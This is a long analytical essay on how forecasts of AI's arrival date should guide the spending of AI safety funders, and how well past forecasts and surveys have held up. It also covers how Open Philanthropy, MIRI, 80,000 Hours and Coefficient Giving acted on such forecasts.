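AI safety donors can be in the same position even if they have identical values, because someone who expects AI soon will want to spend faster than someone who expects it late. A donor who holds 1% of the field's money should therefore not copy the model's recommended spending rate for the whole field. If they think the field should spend 12% a year, they should usually spend nearly everything quickly if it is spending 4%, and should save if it is spending 20%.

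Cook accepted that the objection was fair but guessed that treating the community as one funder works well enough, because its members share the goal of preventing a catastrophe. Sharing that goal removes some conflicts, but donors still disagree about when AI will arrive, and that disagreement is enough to change how each should spend.

### Large donations expected later

The most important donors may not have started giving yet. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, expects AI to produce hundreds of billions of dollars in new charitable funding. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $220 billion in May, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If much of this money goes to AI safety after 2027, existing funders, who are the only ones able to pay for work now, will have less reason to save for those years.

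In a 2026 Forethought podcast, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued instead that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, not before it. They argued that investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold if AI transforms the economy. By then AI systems could also replace human workers, so organisations would no longer have to grow slowly by hiring people. Donors who adapted faster than large institutions might also find extraordinary bargains.

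Manifund's August reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reported that MacAskill's draft suggested a large donor might give away 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants, proposed 30–50%. Spread evenly, Manifund's proposal is about 9–15% of the current budget a year, compared with 1.5% for MacAskill's.

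The reply's main argument is that waiting would shrink a donor's share of total funding. Suppose a donor could provide half of this year's funding by giving $1 billion, but instead waits until the money has grown tenfold to $10 billion. Future donors' wealth is also mostly in AI companies, so their potential giving will have grown tenfold too, from $100 billion a year to $1 trillion. The donor's share would fall from 50% to about 1%. If returns are logarithmic, the good a donor does depends on their share of total funding, so waiting would waste nearly all of the money's value. Cheaper AI labour would not help, because every other donor's money would buy more research as well.

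This argument depends on how much of the new money goes to the same cause. If only 1% did, other donors would provide $10 billion a year, and the patient donor's $10 billion would still be half of the total. At 5%, the donor's share would be about 17%, so waiting would make the gift only a third as valuable. Much of the wealth that Ransohoff describes will go to causes other than AI safety, but a small fraction going to AI safety would be enough to make saving a poor choice for a funder in that field.

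Cook and Corlouer's model lets money grow only in proportion to what the community already has, so it leaves out wealthy donors who arrive from outside. They ran some preliminary tests with a stream of new funders and doubted that including them would substantially change their recommendations. Those tests are weak evidence about the present, because expected donations are now many times larger than the capital in the original model.

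Zvi Mowshowitz objected more strongly to saving. In a passage a reader quoted under *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, he argued that by the time the money is available, people will either have lost already or be winning with plenty of funding. He added that investing in AI companies could speed up the problem the donor wants to solve. Another reader pointed out that MacAskill puts more weight on making a surviving civilisation as good as possible than on preventing extinction. A donor with that priority has better reasons to save, because they may be able to do more once the intelligence explosion has begun.

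### Can good projects absorb the money?

In Cook and Corlouer's model, money turns into research as soon as the funder spends it. But real organisations need time to hire people, learn what works and earn trust. Manifund argues that this is a reason to give sooner, because each grant made now helps an organisation prepare for larger grants later. Donors also need time to see which of their grants succeeded.

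Suppose a field can use $100 million well this year, and that this amount can grow by 50% a year as long as donors keep funding it. Over four years, the field can use about $810 million well. If donors wait two years before starting, it can use only $250 million well by the same date. Even a tenfold return on their investments would not make up for the lost growth, because the organisations would still be too small to use the extra money well.

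Forethought expects AI workers to remove much of this limit. But MacAskill worried that his whole argument might fail if large-scale giving depends on learning from the real world step by step. Extra thinking cannot speed up a two-year trial or give an organisation a ten-year reputation. Some physical work has the same problem, and one reader of the Manifund post gave the examples of growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories.

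The need for calendar time is a reason to start early, but also a reason not to spend everything at once. In the example, a funder who gave $500 million in the first year would give $400 million more than the field could use well. Cook and Corlouer's equations understate this problem in two ways. They keep returns constant from year to year, although funders can make later spending more productive by supporting new organisations and hiring more grant assessors. They also assume that extra money always produces some benefit, however small.

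Extra money can do harm. Forethought's podcast mentions the risk that overspending will attract grifters or distort a field. A poor project can also take up good researchers' time, damage relations with officials or give the field a reputation for waste. One reader of the 2022 model thought lowering standards enough to reach its recommended spending rates would clearly be a terrible idea, and suspected donors might already be funding every project that did more good than harm.

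MacAskill thought existing opportunities could use perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund replied that it was easy to find larger ones, citing the $20 billion that people would spend on the 2026 American elections. Campaigns can spend that much, but the total doesn't show how much good another billion would do. A funder who cannot find enough good projects to meet a high recommended spending rate should help create more by recruiting founders and people who can assess grants, rather than fund worse ones.

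MacAskill and Manifund agree more about this kind of spending than you would expect from their percentages. MacAskill thinks the best use of money now will often be grants that help donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Manifund believes ordinary grants to promising organisations usually do this anyway. A large funder can test that belief by checking whether the organisations it supports can use more money well each year.

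Small donors have less reason to wait, because a donor with $50,000 will not exhaust the good opportunities in a field that can use hundreds of millions of dollars. Forethought also considers the case for saving much weaker for them. Small donors can give to the best project they can find this year.

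## How accurate have the forecasts been, and what would a better one be worth?

A funder that changes its spending because of a forecast needs to know how far to trust the forecasters. It can already check some of their predictions, such as those about test scores and revenue, against the actual figures. It can't score a forecast of when AI will arrive until AI arrives. Until then, it can judge those forecasts only indirectly, by looking at how forecasters have revised their dates and whether their answers are consistent with each other.

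### Benchmarks and revenue

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of predictions by superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), AI experts, the general public and the leaders of AI companies. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. The experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and someone who expected their six-month promises to take 6 to 18 months would have done well.

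Many of these predictions came from LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members regularly answer questions about AI. Todd joined in August 2025 and forecast scores on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. He expected faster progress than most, but AI's score reached 94% when he thought that was still more than three years away.

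| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
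| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

*AI 2027*, in the last row, is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Todd calls it especially aggressive but also one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, because events overall have moved 70–90% as fast as it described.

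Todd gives two reasons for his early misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

The first reason makes the table weaker evidence than it looks. If forecasters wrongly expected progress to slow, their forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue would all have been too low. The six misses would then share a cause, which would make them closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

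A different set of forecasts was much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers to a survey with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Todd expected a lower FrontierMath score than they did, even though he answered months later and his forecast was for a date a year further off. So "almost everyone underestimated it" is a fair summary of the forecasters Todd looked at, but some people predicted 2025 progress fairly accurately.

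Very few people foresaw what AI would do in research mathematics. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that in 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of a Millennium solution by December 2027 at 7%, partly because he thought AI might find it much harder to come up with new ideas than to solve difficult problems with known answers.

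### What the surveys of researchers show

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about arrival dates since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the answers of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. Some estimated when machines would be able to outdo human workers at every task, and others when they could do so in every occupation. Both groups were estimating when this would be feasible, not when employers would adopt the machines.

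| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The occupation date for 2016 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), whose respondents put it 122 years away. The bottom row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, which AI Impacts released in September 2026.

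The gap between the two columns has never been less than 56 years. It is hard to justify, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. People answering the occupation question first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through real jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may also have answered about adoption despite the instructions, or pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The jobs they named were most often in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced fastest.

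A smaller change of wording also moved the dates considerably. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents a set of years and asked for the probability of reaching each milestone by each year. They gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked for the years. The median wait for machines that could do every task was 34 years in the first group and 17 in the second. The published figure combines both with equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

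The result also depends on the statistical method. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates the impact of taking the median curve instead as high, and the confidence that this would be an improvement as very low.

Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected machines to do every task better than people moved 13 years earlier. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had based the general date on the specific ones, the two should have moved more closely together. They had just seen the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and may have revised their overall impression of AI without rethinking the details. The answers from December 2024 are also inconsistent. Researchers expected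 machines to do every task better than people by 2042, but not to solve a famous mathematics problem until around 2054. Each person answered only some of the questions, which may explain part of the mismatch.

It is also unclear whether the sample is biased toward earlier or later dates. Only 10% of those invited to the latest survey replied, and Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the survey found its names. Those staff might well have given earlier dates. The 2026 review of methods raises the opposite concern, that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

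The surveys are still good evidence that researchers as a group are very uncertain and that their predicted dates have moved earlier. But because of one word, a planner who takes "2042" from one column would make completely different plans from a colleague who takes "2098" from the other.

### A panel that contradicts itself

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later survey of LEAP's members, from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. AGI here means a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

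Panellists were therefore predicting what other panellists would say, which readers can easily forget. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The average expert had instead predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the difference.

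The same panellists forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median date for reaching 8 hours, only one and a quarter doublings later, was 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 would take more than two years. It seems likely that the experts extended the trend for the short-run question and relied on a general sense of how fast technology moves for the long-run one, though some may have had reasons to expect such a sharp slowdown.

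Before the survey had even closed, METR tested a new model and measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the forecast for December.

### The swing of 2025

Well-informed opinion shifted sharply towards early arrival at the start of 2025, then partly shifted back. The first shift followed OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model at the end of 2024. o3 scored 24% on the FrontierMath benchmark, where the previous best was 2%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this score was above the median forecast for the end of 2025, and people who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts. *AI 2027*, which places its decisive moment in October 2027, appeared a few months later.

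By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to December 2030. Twyman, in *The Approach of the 2030s*, attributes the delay to AI taking over programming more slowly than expected. The AI Futures Project then moved its dates earlier by about a year and a half in April 2026, and moved them earlier again in November.

The retreat looks larger than it was because *AI 2027* described the most likely course of events, while forecasters usually report medians. Kokotajlo's most likely year in early 2026 was 2028, so by that measure he had moved by about one year, not three.

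Even so, a forecast that moves later by a year or more and back again within 18 months is a poor basis for irreversible decisions. Todd's account of his own errors suggests that opinion was so unstable because forecasters were choosing between two trends, and every new model or disappointing month led them to put more weight on one or the other.

### Does a slow record mean the arrival dates are too late?

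How much a funder should learn from AI test scores depends on why AI might arrive late. Suppose a funder gives equal odds to a fast scenario, where AI arrives around 2030, and a slow one, where it arrives around 2045. If the 2026 test scores of 94% were four times as likely in the fast scenario, the funder should raise the probability of that scenario from 50% to 80%. But if the slow scenario is slow only because society takes decades to adopt what AI can do, those scores are equally likely in both, and the funder should stay at 50%.

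So the record is strongest as evidence against people who expected late dates because they thought AI would fail at things it has now done. Todd, for example, thought AI might solve textbook problems for years without having new ideas, and that reason for expecting a late date is now much weaker. The record is only slight evidence against someone who expected AI to be brilliant at mathematics while the economy carried on regardless. Todd also predicted that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and on GDP and employment he has been right so far.

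In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the claim that AI will improve very fast from the claim that it will transform the world. He thinks the first claim has clearly proved right, and that this makes the absence of growth and job losses more puzzling. His argument is a fair challenge to forecasts of mass unemployment, but a weaker one to forecasts of automated AI research, which could happen inside a few companies before it affects the rest of the economy.

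The record also doesn't show whose forecasts of AGI's arrival to trust. Company leaders did well over 18 months, but they have some control over what their companies build and an interest in sounding confident. Reading their six-month promises as 6 to 18 months worked, and the same correction would turn a forecast of AGI in two years into two to six years, but nobody knows whether it works over longer periods. The superforecasters' median of 2047 deserves less weight after their poor results. How much less depends on whether they share the mistake behind those results, and their time-horizon answers suggest that some do, since they put an 8-hour time horizon in 2028.

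### How much is the right forecast worth?

The value of information is how much better a decision should turn out if one learns something before making it. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated it with the spending model from the previous section. The funder is unsure between a short forecast, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, Metaculus's at the time, with a median of 2039. After some research, it changes how much it believes each of them and adopts the best spending plan for its new view. The gain is:

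gain = U(new plan) ÷ U(old plan) − 1

Here U is the discounted chance that AGI goes well, and the funder calculates both values using its new beliefs. The gain is therefore how much U the funder would have lost by keeping the old plan.

Moving from near certainty in the wrong forecast to near certainty in the right one raises U by roughly 20% to 40%, but the post's figures are inconsistent. Its summary gives 40% for a funder who switches from medium to short timelines and 20% for the reverse. The worked examples give 20% and 35% for the two directions, or 18% and 45% in a second model, in which a community builds up its capacity and then uses it. Cook's discussion of the full results also reverses the summary's order, finding the largest gains among people who are wrongly confident of short timelines. All the inputs are guesses, so the rough size of the gain is more reliable than any claim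 about which switch gains more.

Changing the funder's belief by less than 10 percentage points gains almost nothing, because the best plan hardly changes and U is nearly flat around it. In a simpler case, a funder splits its budget between work for early arrival and work for late arrival. Each has logarithmic returns and is useless if the other happens. The best share for early arrival then equals its probability. A funder who plans on 50% when the right figure is 60% does as badly as if it had lost 2% of its budget. If the right figure is 90%, the error is four times as large, but the equivalent loss is about fifteen times as large, at 31% of the budget.

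Cook's figures for blends of the two forecasts show what 10 points means in years.

| Belief in the short forecast | One chance in four by | Median | Three chances in four by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 75% | 2025 | 2028 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2026 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 25% | 2027 | 2033 | 2051 |
| 0% | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 |

In the middle of the table, a change of 10 percentage points moves the median by about a year, so a funder near 50% can ignore most monthly updates. Ord's median was 12 years away when he gave it, and Kokotajlo's was 5. That difference is several times larger than a one-year shift and worth some effort to resolve. The table may also explain part of the 2025 swing, because someone undecided between a fast trend and a slow one can move their median by several years without learning very much.

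### Who gains most?

According to Cook, funders who are sure AI will arrive early have the most to lose if they are wrong, particularly on hard problems. They spend quickly and can't get the money back if AI doesn't arrive early. Timing matters less on easy problems, because the funder is likely to succeed on almost any schedule.

This warning carried less weight in 2022 for two reasons. Much of the work people did in a hurry also trained them for later, and funders were spending too slowly even for the medium forecast, so spending faster was right under either forecast. Slow spending had also left so much useful work undone that someone newly convinced of early arrival could gain more than the model implies. Funding has grown a great deal since then, and both reasons for worrying less about overconfidence are now weaker.

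A confident person might gain the most from a correction, but can expect less from research because it probably won't change their mind. In the budget example, perfect knowledge of whether AI would come early is worth as much as doubling the budget to a funder who puts the chance of that at 50%, but only as much as a 38% increase to one who puts it at 90%. Cook likewise expects better returns for people whose views could easily change. The budget figures are upper limits, because real forecasting research is much less informative than perfect knowledge.

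Forecasting also takes time away from other work. Cook's toy model, which he calls highly flawed, calculates how much a period of thinking must improve someone's later work to make up for the time it takes. To break even, six months of thinking must make later work 11% more productive if AI is 5 years away, but only 3% if it is 17 years away. For an individual, forecasting is therefore hardest to justify when AI is close, even though the answer is most urgent then.

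### The case for stopping

In April 2025 a campaigner for a pause in frontier AI development argued that people should talk much less about timelines. The campaigner thought the risk had been too high and too close for at least two years, and that demanding a pause makes sense whether dangerous systems are two years away or ten. The campaigner also suspected that people enjoy discussing timelines as a game with a right answer, and had seen this do real damage when some of them dropped projects that would peak in 2029, spent months looking for faster ones, and ended up with worse ones.

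Cook's results support part of this. Small updates rarely justify a change of plan, and the time lost to a search that takes months can easily outweigh the gain. But the argument is much weaker for a funder choosing a spending rate, who can lose much of its impact by being badly wrong. Even campaigners for a pause face choices that depend on the date, such as whether to lobby current officials or spend years building a mass movement.

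The replies were mostly about persuasion. One commenter argued that careful forecasts had already drawn the attention of people in government who would otherwise have worked on something else, and that a specific scenario can counter a vague sense that disaster is inevitable. The campaigner answered that timelines frighten newcomers and lead listeners to quibble over dates, and that the public could be persuaded without them. Both accepted that forecasting competes with other work for money and talent, and the commenter was unsure whether forecasting was getting too much of them. A forecast that wouldn't change anything the funder does can still be worth paying for if it helps convince a minister, so the two sides were partly valuing different things.

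Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, announced a $68 million, three-year renewal for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That is more than double what it gave Epoch over the previous four years. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, with more work on benchmarks and data and new programmes on the economics of AI.

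The grant comes to about $23 million a year, a little over 2% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and related work in 2026. It would cover its cost if better information made the rest of that money 2% or 3% more effective, even before counting any benefit to governments and other donors who use the same data for free. That is well below Cook's 20% to 40%, although the funder thinks most of its work is worth doing even if AI arrives late, so a new date would change less of it. The economic data may be the more valuable part of what the grant pays for. Forecasters who disagree about whether the arrival date is 2030 or 2045 now mostly agree that AI will keep passing tests, so measurements of its effects on firms and jobs are more likely to show which of them is right.

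## What have funders and research organisations done with the forecasts?

Three organisations have publicly explained how the arrival date of AI figured in four of their major decisions. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in 2024 that it was putting policy ahead of research, and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AGI in 2025. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is on course to almost triple its AI grants this year. Because the people who made these decisions also wrote the explanations, the explanations are good evidence of which forecasts the organisations used, but weaker evidence of how much the forecasts mattered compared with money, staff and other factors.

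### Open Philanthropy: a one-in-ten chance

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. By transformative AI he meant AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would support a figure of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. The funding decision did not depend on a median estimate of the arrival date, and Karnofsky thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away.

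His companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains how he used the number in the decision. Karnofsky thought the stakes outweighed the 90% discount on work that matters only if AI arrives by 2036. If he had considered the chance of arrival by then negligible, AI risk would still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but a less important one.

He used 20 years because he regarded that as urgent for a philanthropist, since donors have often waited a very long time for results, especially when helping a new field grow. The possibility of early arrival also changed his view of whether useful work could be done now. He had long put weight on the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that current technical work would be irrelevant. That argument is much weaker if arrival is 15 years away rather than 60.

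In 2016, Open Philanthropy mainly committed its senior staff's time, which was scarcer than its money. Karnofsky wasn't sure it would find any very large grants to make that year. He preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios, above all getting more technically skilled people to think about the risks. He promised a formal review after about a year.

Karnofsky also listed findings that would have lowered his estimate. He had been discussing the main unsolved problems in AI with a few technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. He would have lowered his estimate if the list of problems had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers' own estimates had been lower. He would also have thought quite differently if expert surveys had given a much later date for a 10% chance, or if computers had clearly been several decades away from matching the brain's raw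 processing power. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser had reviewed the surveys and trends for the investigation, but Karnofsky gave the private discussions much more weight. He acknowledged that the advisers were his friends and not a representative sample. Outsiders also had no way to check what the advisers had told him.

The bet has turned out well. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to students whose side project was to set up a summer programme for software engineers moving into AI safety. The project became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The funder chose this example because it succeeded, but MATS still took about seven years to reach that size, which supports Karnofsky's view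 that a field-building donor should treat a 20-year window as urgent.

### A long report for a modest threshold

Open Philanthropy later tried to make the estimate more rigorous. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used the human brain as a guide to how much computation a developer would need to train a transformative model, then estimated when that much would become affordable.

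Cotra explained the steps in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). A synapse, the connection between two brain cells, fires about once a second and does the equivalent of 1 to 10 arithmetic operations each time. That puts the brain at roughly 10^15 operations a second. Cotra assumed that a transformative model built in 2020 would have to be about ten times larger, because engineers usually do worse than evolution (she compared cameras with eyes), though the model wouldn't need every human ability. She then used trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that size. Her estimates in the three central versions ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations. Finally, she projected how soon better algorithms, cheaper hardware and bigger budgets would make such a training run affordable.

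The forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Open Philanthropy needed to know the near-term probability more than the median. Cotra told Filan that the most important threshold was whether someone could make a compelling case for a probability in the "tens of percent" within 10 to 20 years. With such a case, the funder would put more money into AI risk and could choose more specifically what to support, since it might already know which companies would build the technology and roughly how. It could also persuade people to join the work, which is difficult when the only argument for early arrival is that nobody can rule it out.

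Cotra expected a much larger change of plan if the plausible range had instead been 40 to 80 years. She thought Open Philanthropy would have talked less about AI and cared more about slow, broad projects, such as work with secondary-school students or education that takes a generation to have an effect. It would have tried to reach the parents of future AI researchers.

The estimated chance of arrival by 2036 mattered most, but it was also fragile. When Cotra removed all progress in algorithms from the model during the interview, it dropped from about 20% to 12%, a fall of two fifths, while the chance by 2100 fell by only about a quarter. Someone who tested only the long-run forecast would have been too confident in the early one.

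The report supported bets Open Philanthropy was already making, so it changed less than a reader might expect from its length. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) then raised the chance of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved the median from about 2050 to about 2040. Part of the shift came from a lower bar for what counted as arrival. Cotra had pictured AI doing almost everything a remote worker could do, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough. A funder who compared only the two medians would have wrongly attributed the whole shift to faster progress.

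Cotra's revision more than doubled her estimate of the chance of arrival by 2036. In theory, this was a reason to favour AI over causes such as biosecurity. She didn't expect it to shift funding in practice, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to fund more AI work than its staff could find and assess. The main effect she foresaw was that she and others would speak more urgently when recruiting.

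### Did the median control the money anyway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025), co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that a median forecast of 30 years until AI's arrival and a low estimate of its danger controlled where Open Philanthropy's money went. He recalls its staff telling him in person that Cotra's report represented the views on which MIRI's chances of funding would depend. He invites people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong, but says that a public concession of a 10% chance of arrival by 2036 would not count.

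Open Philanthropy had no official forecast. Cotra marked her report as a work in progress that did not represent the institution's view, and Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* says the organisation has no institutional view. These disclaimers don't answer Yudkowsky, who is asking which beliefs influenced grants.

A researcher who had worked at CHAI, a Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that "about 30 years" was a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's median forecast in 2020. But the researcher thought it made little difference to technical grants, because people nearly always want to act on the possibility that AI arrives early, the case in which they have more influence. Another commenter, on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally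 expected AI earlier than Cotra's report did. In 2017, some close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff expected it within 10 to 20 years.

The evidence is against Yudkowsky on the decision to enter the field. Karnofsky's posts and Cotra's interview both justify that decision by a less-than-even chance of early arrival, and both predate the argument. His complaint about pace and about who got funded is harder to dismiss. A 15% chance of arrival by 2036 is a good reason to work on AI, but a funder who sees an 85% chance of having longer is under less pressure to hurry, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy was probably spending less than 3% of its AI money a year. The chance of early arrival could have determined whether it worked on AI, while the median forecast influenced how fast it moved.

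Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the Bio Anchors report's disputed assumptions were vindicated but that its median date, in the 2050s, is no longer plausible. Waiting for that date would have left a funder badly late, while one who acted on the report's 10% chance of arrival by 2031 would have been at work for years by now.

### MIRI: too little time for the research

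MIRI worked for many years on the theory of how to make very capable AI safe. In a January 2024 strategy update, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would continue some research but would probably put policy and communication first. Its aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

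This judgement compares two speeds and doesn't depend on a particular year. As an invented example, suppose AI has a 40% chance of arriving in 5 years, a 35% chance of arriving in 10 and a 25% chance of arriving in 20. Suppose also that the research has a 1% chance of being ready after 5 years, 4% after 10, 9% after 15, 15% after 20 and 25% after 30. The chance that the research is ready in time is then under 6%. An agreement that delayed AI by ten years would raise it to 15%, and so would learning for certain that AI was 20 years away. For someone this pessimistic about the research, it would probably not be ready in time even if AI arrived late, so the difficulty estimate matters more than the date.

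Bourgon also had a reason unrelated to speed, which was that policymakers and the public had become more willing to discuss extinction from AI after the release of ChatGPT. This made government action look more achievable. MIRI's old plan had come to look worse and its new one better, and either change alone might have justified shifting some of its effort.

The update implies a condition for reversing course. Bourgon was pessimistic about research succeeding if policy failed to buy more time, so a successful halt would renew the case for the work MIRI had demoted. New evidence that alignment was easier than MIRI believed should have the same effect, even if the expected arrival date did not change.

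Paul Christiano shared much of this urgency but drew the opposite conclusion when he returned to theoretical research in 2026. He and MIRI disagree about how far research can get and what else could reduce the danger. A more accurate forecast of the arrival date would not resolve most of that disagreement.

### 80,000 Hours: from "by 2030" to "within the next decade"

80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to do good, had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In 2025 it decided how to divide its own effort. In the original announcement, it called AGI by 2030 plausible, which was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also argued that the best time to influence AGI was before laws and norms were set.

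80,000 Hours kept its existing articles and podcasts online but greatly raised its bar for new material on subjects other than AI, because writing about other causes took time away from AI. It would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI. It would keep listing other jobs on its job board, but more selectively, since adding them took little time away from finding AI jobs. It still went ahead with one slow project, publishing its general career guide as a book, because the text was nearly finished and it expected the book to reach new readers.

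80,000 Hours has since moved its forecast later. Until January 2026 the web version, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, referred to "AGI by 2030", and it now refers to AGI within the next decade. In a note, the organisation says it still considers arrival by 2030 plausible but thinks 2030 to 2035 is more likely, and it gives each period a probability of less than half.

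Those statements are consistent with very different forecasts. They would fit a 30% chance of arrival by 2030, 40% in the following five years and 30% later. They would also fit 15%, 25% and 60% for the same periods, which would put the median after 2035. A student deciding whether to start a doctorate would want to know which forecast is closer to the truth.

The strategy stayed the same when the forecast date changed. That is reasonable if the strategy depended on AGI being plausible within about ten years, because the revised forecast still allows for that. It would be more worrying if the strategy had become too established for a forecast to affect it. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, but a condition for abandoning the strategy, stated in advance, would help.

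80,000 Hours set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its approach and planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about AI's likely path or about its own impact. In 2026 it still describes this as a plan on its web page and lists no specific sign. It could promise to restart research into other careers if its staff's estimated probability of AGI by 2035 fell below 20%. It would be best to choose such a number early, before most of the staff are people who joined to work on AGI.

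The change could be hard to reverse. One reader of the announcement wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AGI work under a separate name, because newer projects could not quickly replace a general careers service that had been refined and had built trust over 13 years. The same reader argued that if transformative AI is five years away, people working on nuclear and biological risks need to be at their most effective now, whether or not they believe the forecast. A staff member replied that a separate website was still possible, but that the main question was how to use their existing staff and website, and the site did not reflect the urgency they felt. They promised to check for unexpected downsides and to watch whether events matched their expectations.

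Old articles remain available, so readers lose little at first. The loss grows as the articles go out of date and researchers who know other fields move on.

### Coefficient Giving: a billion dollars and two kinds of team

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

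The forecast behind this is loose, with no median or probability. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and that their timelines had shortened because of their daily use of AI, new capabilities, AI that writes software, and the leading companies' revenue. They also said that they were uncertain, and that most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI arrived late.

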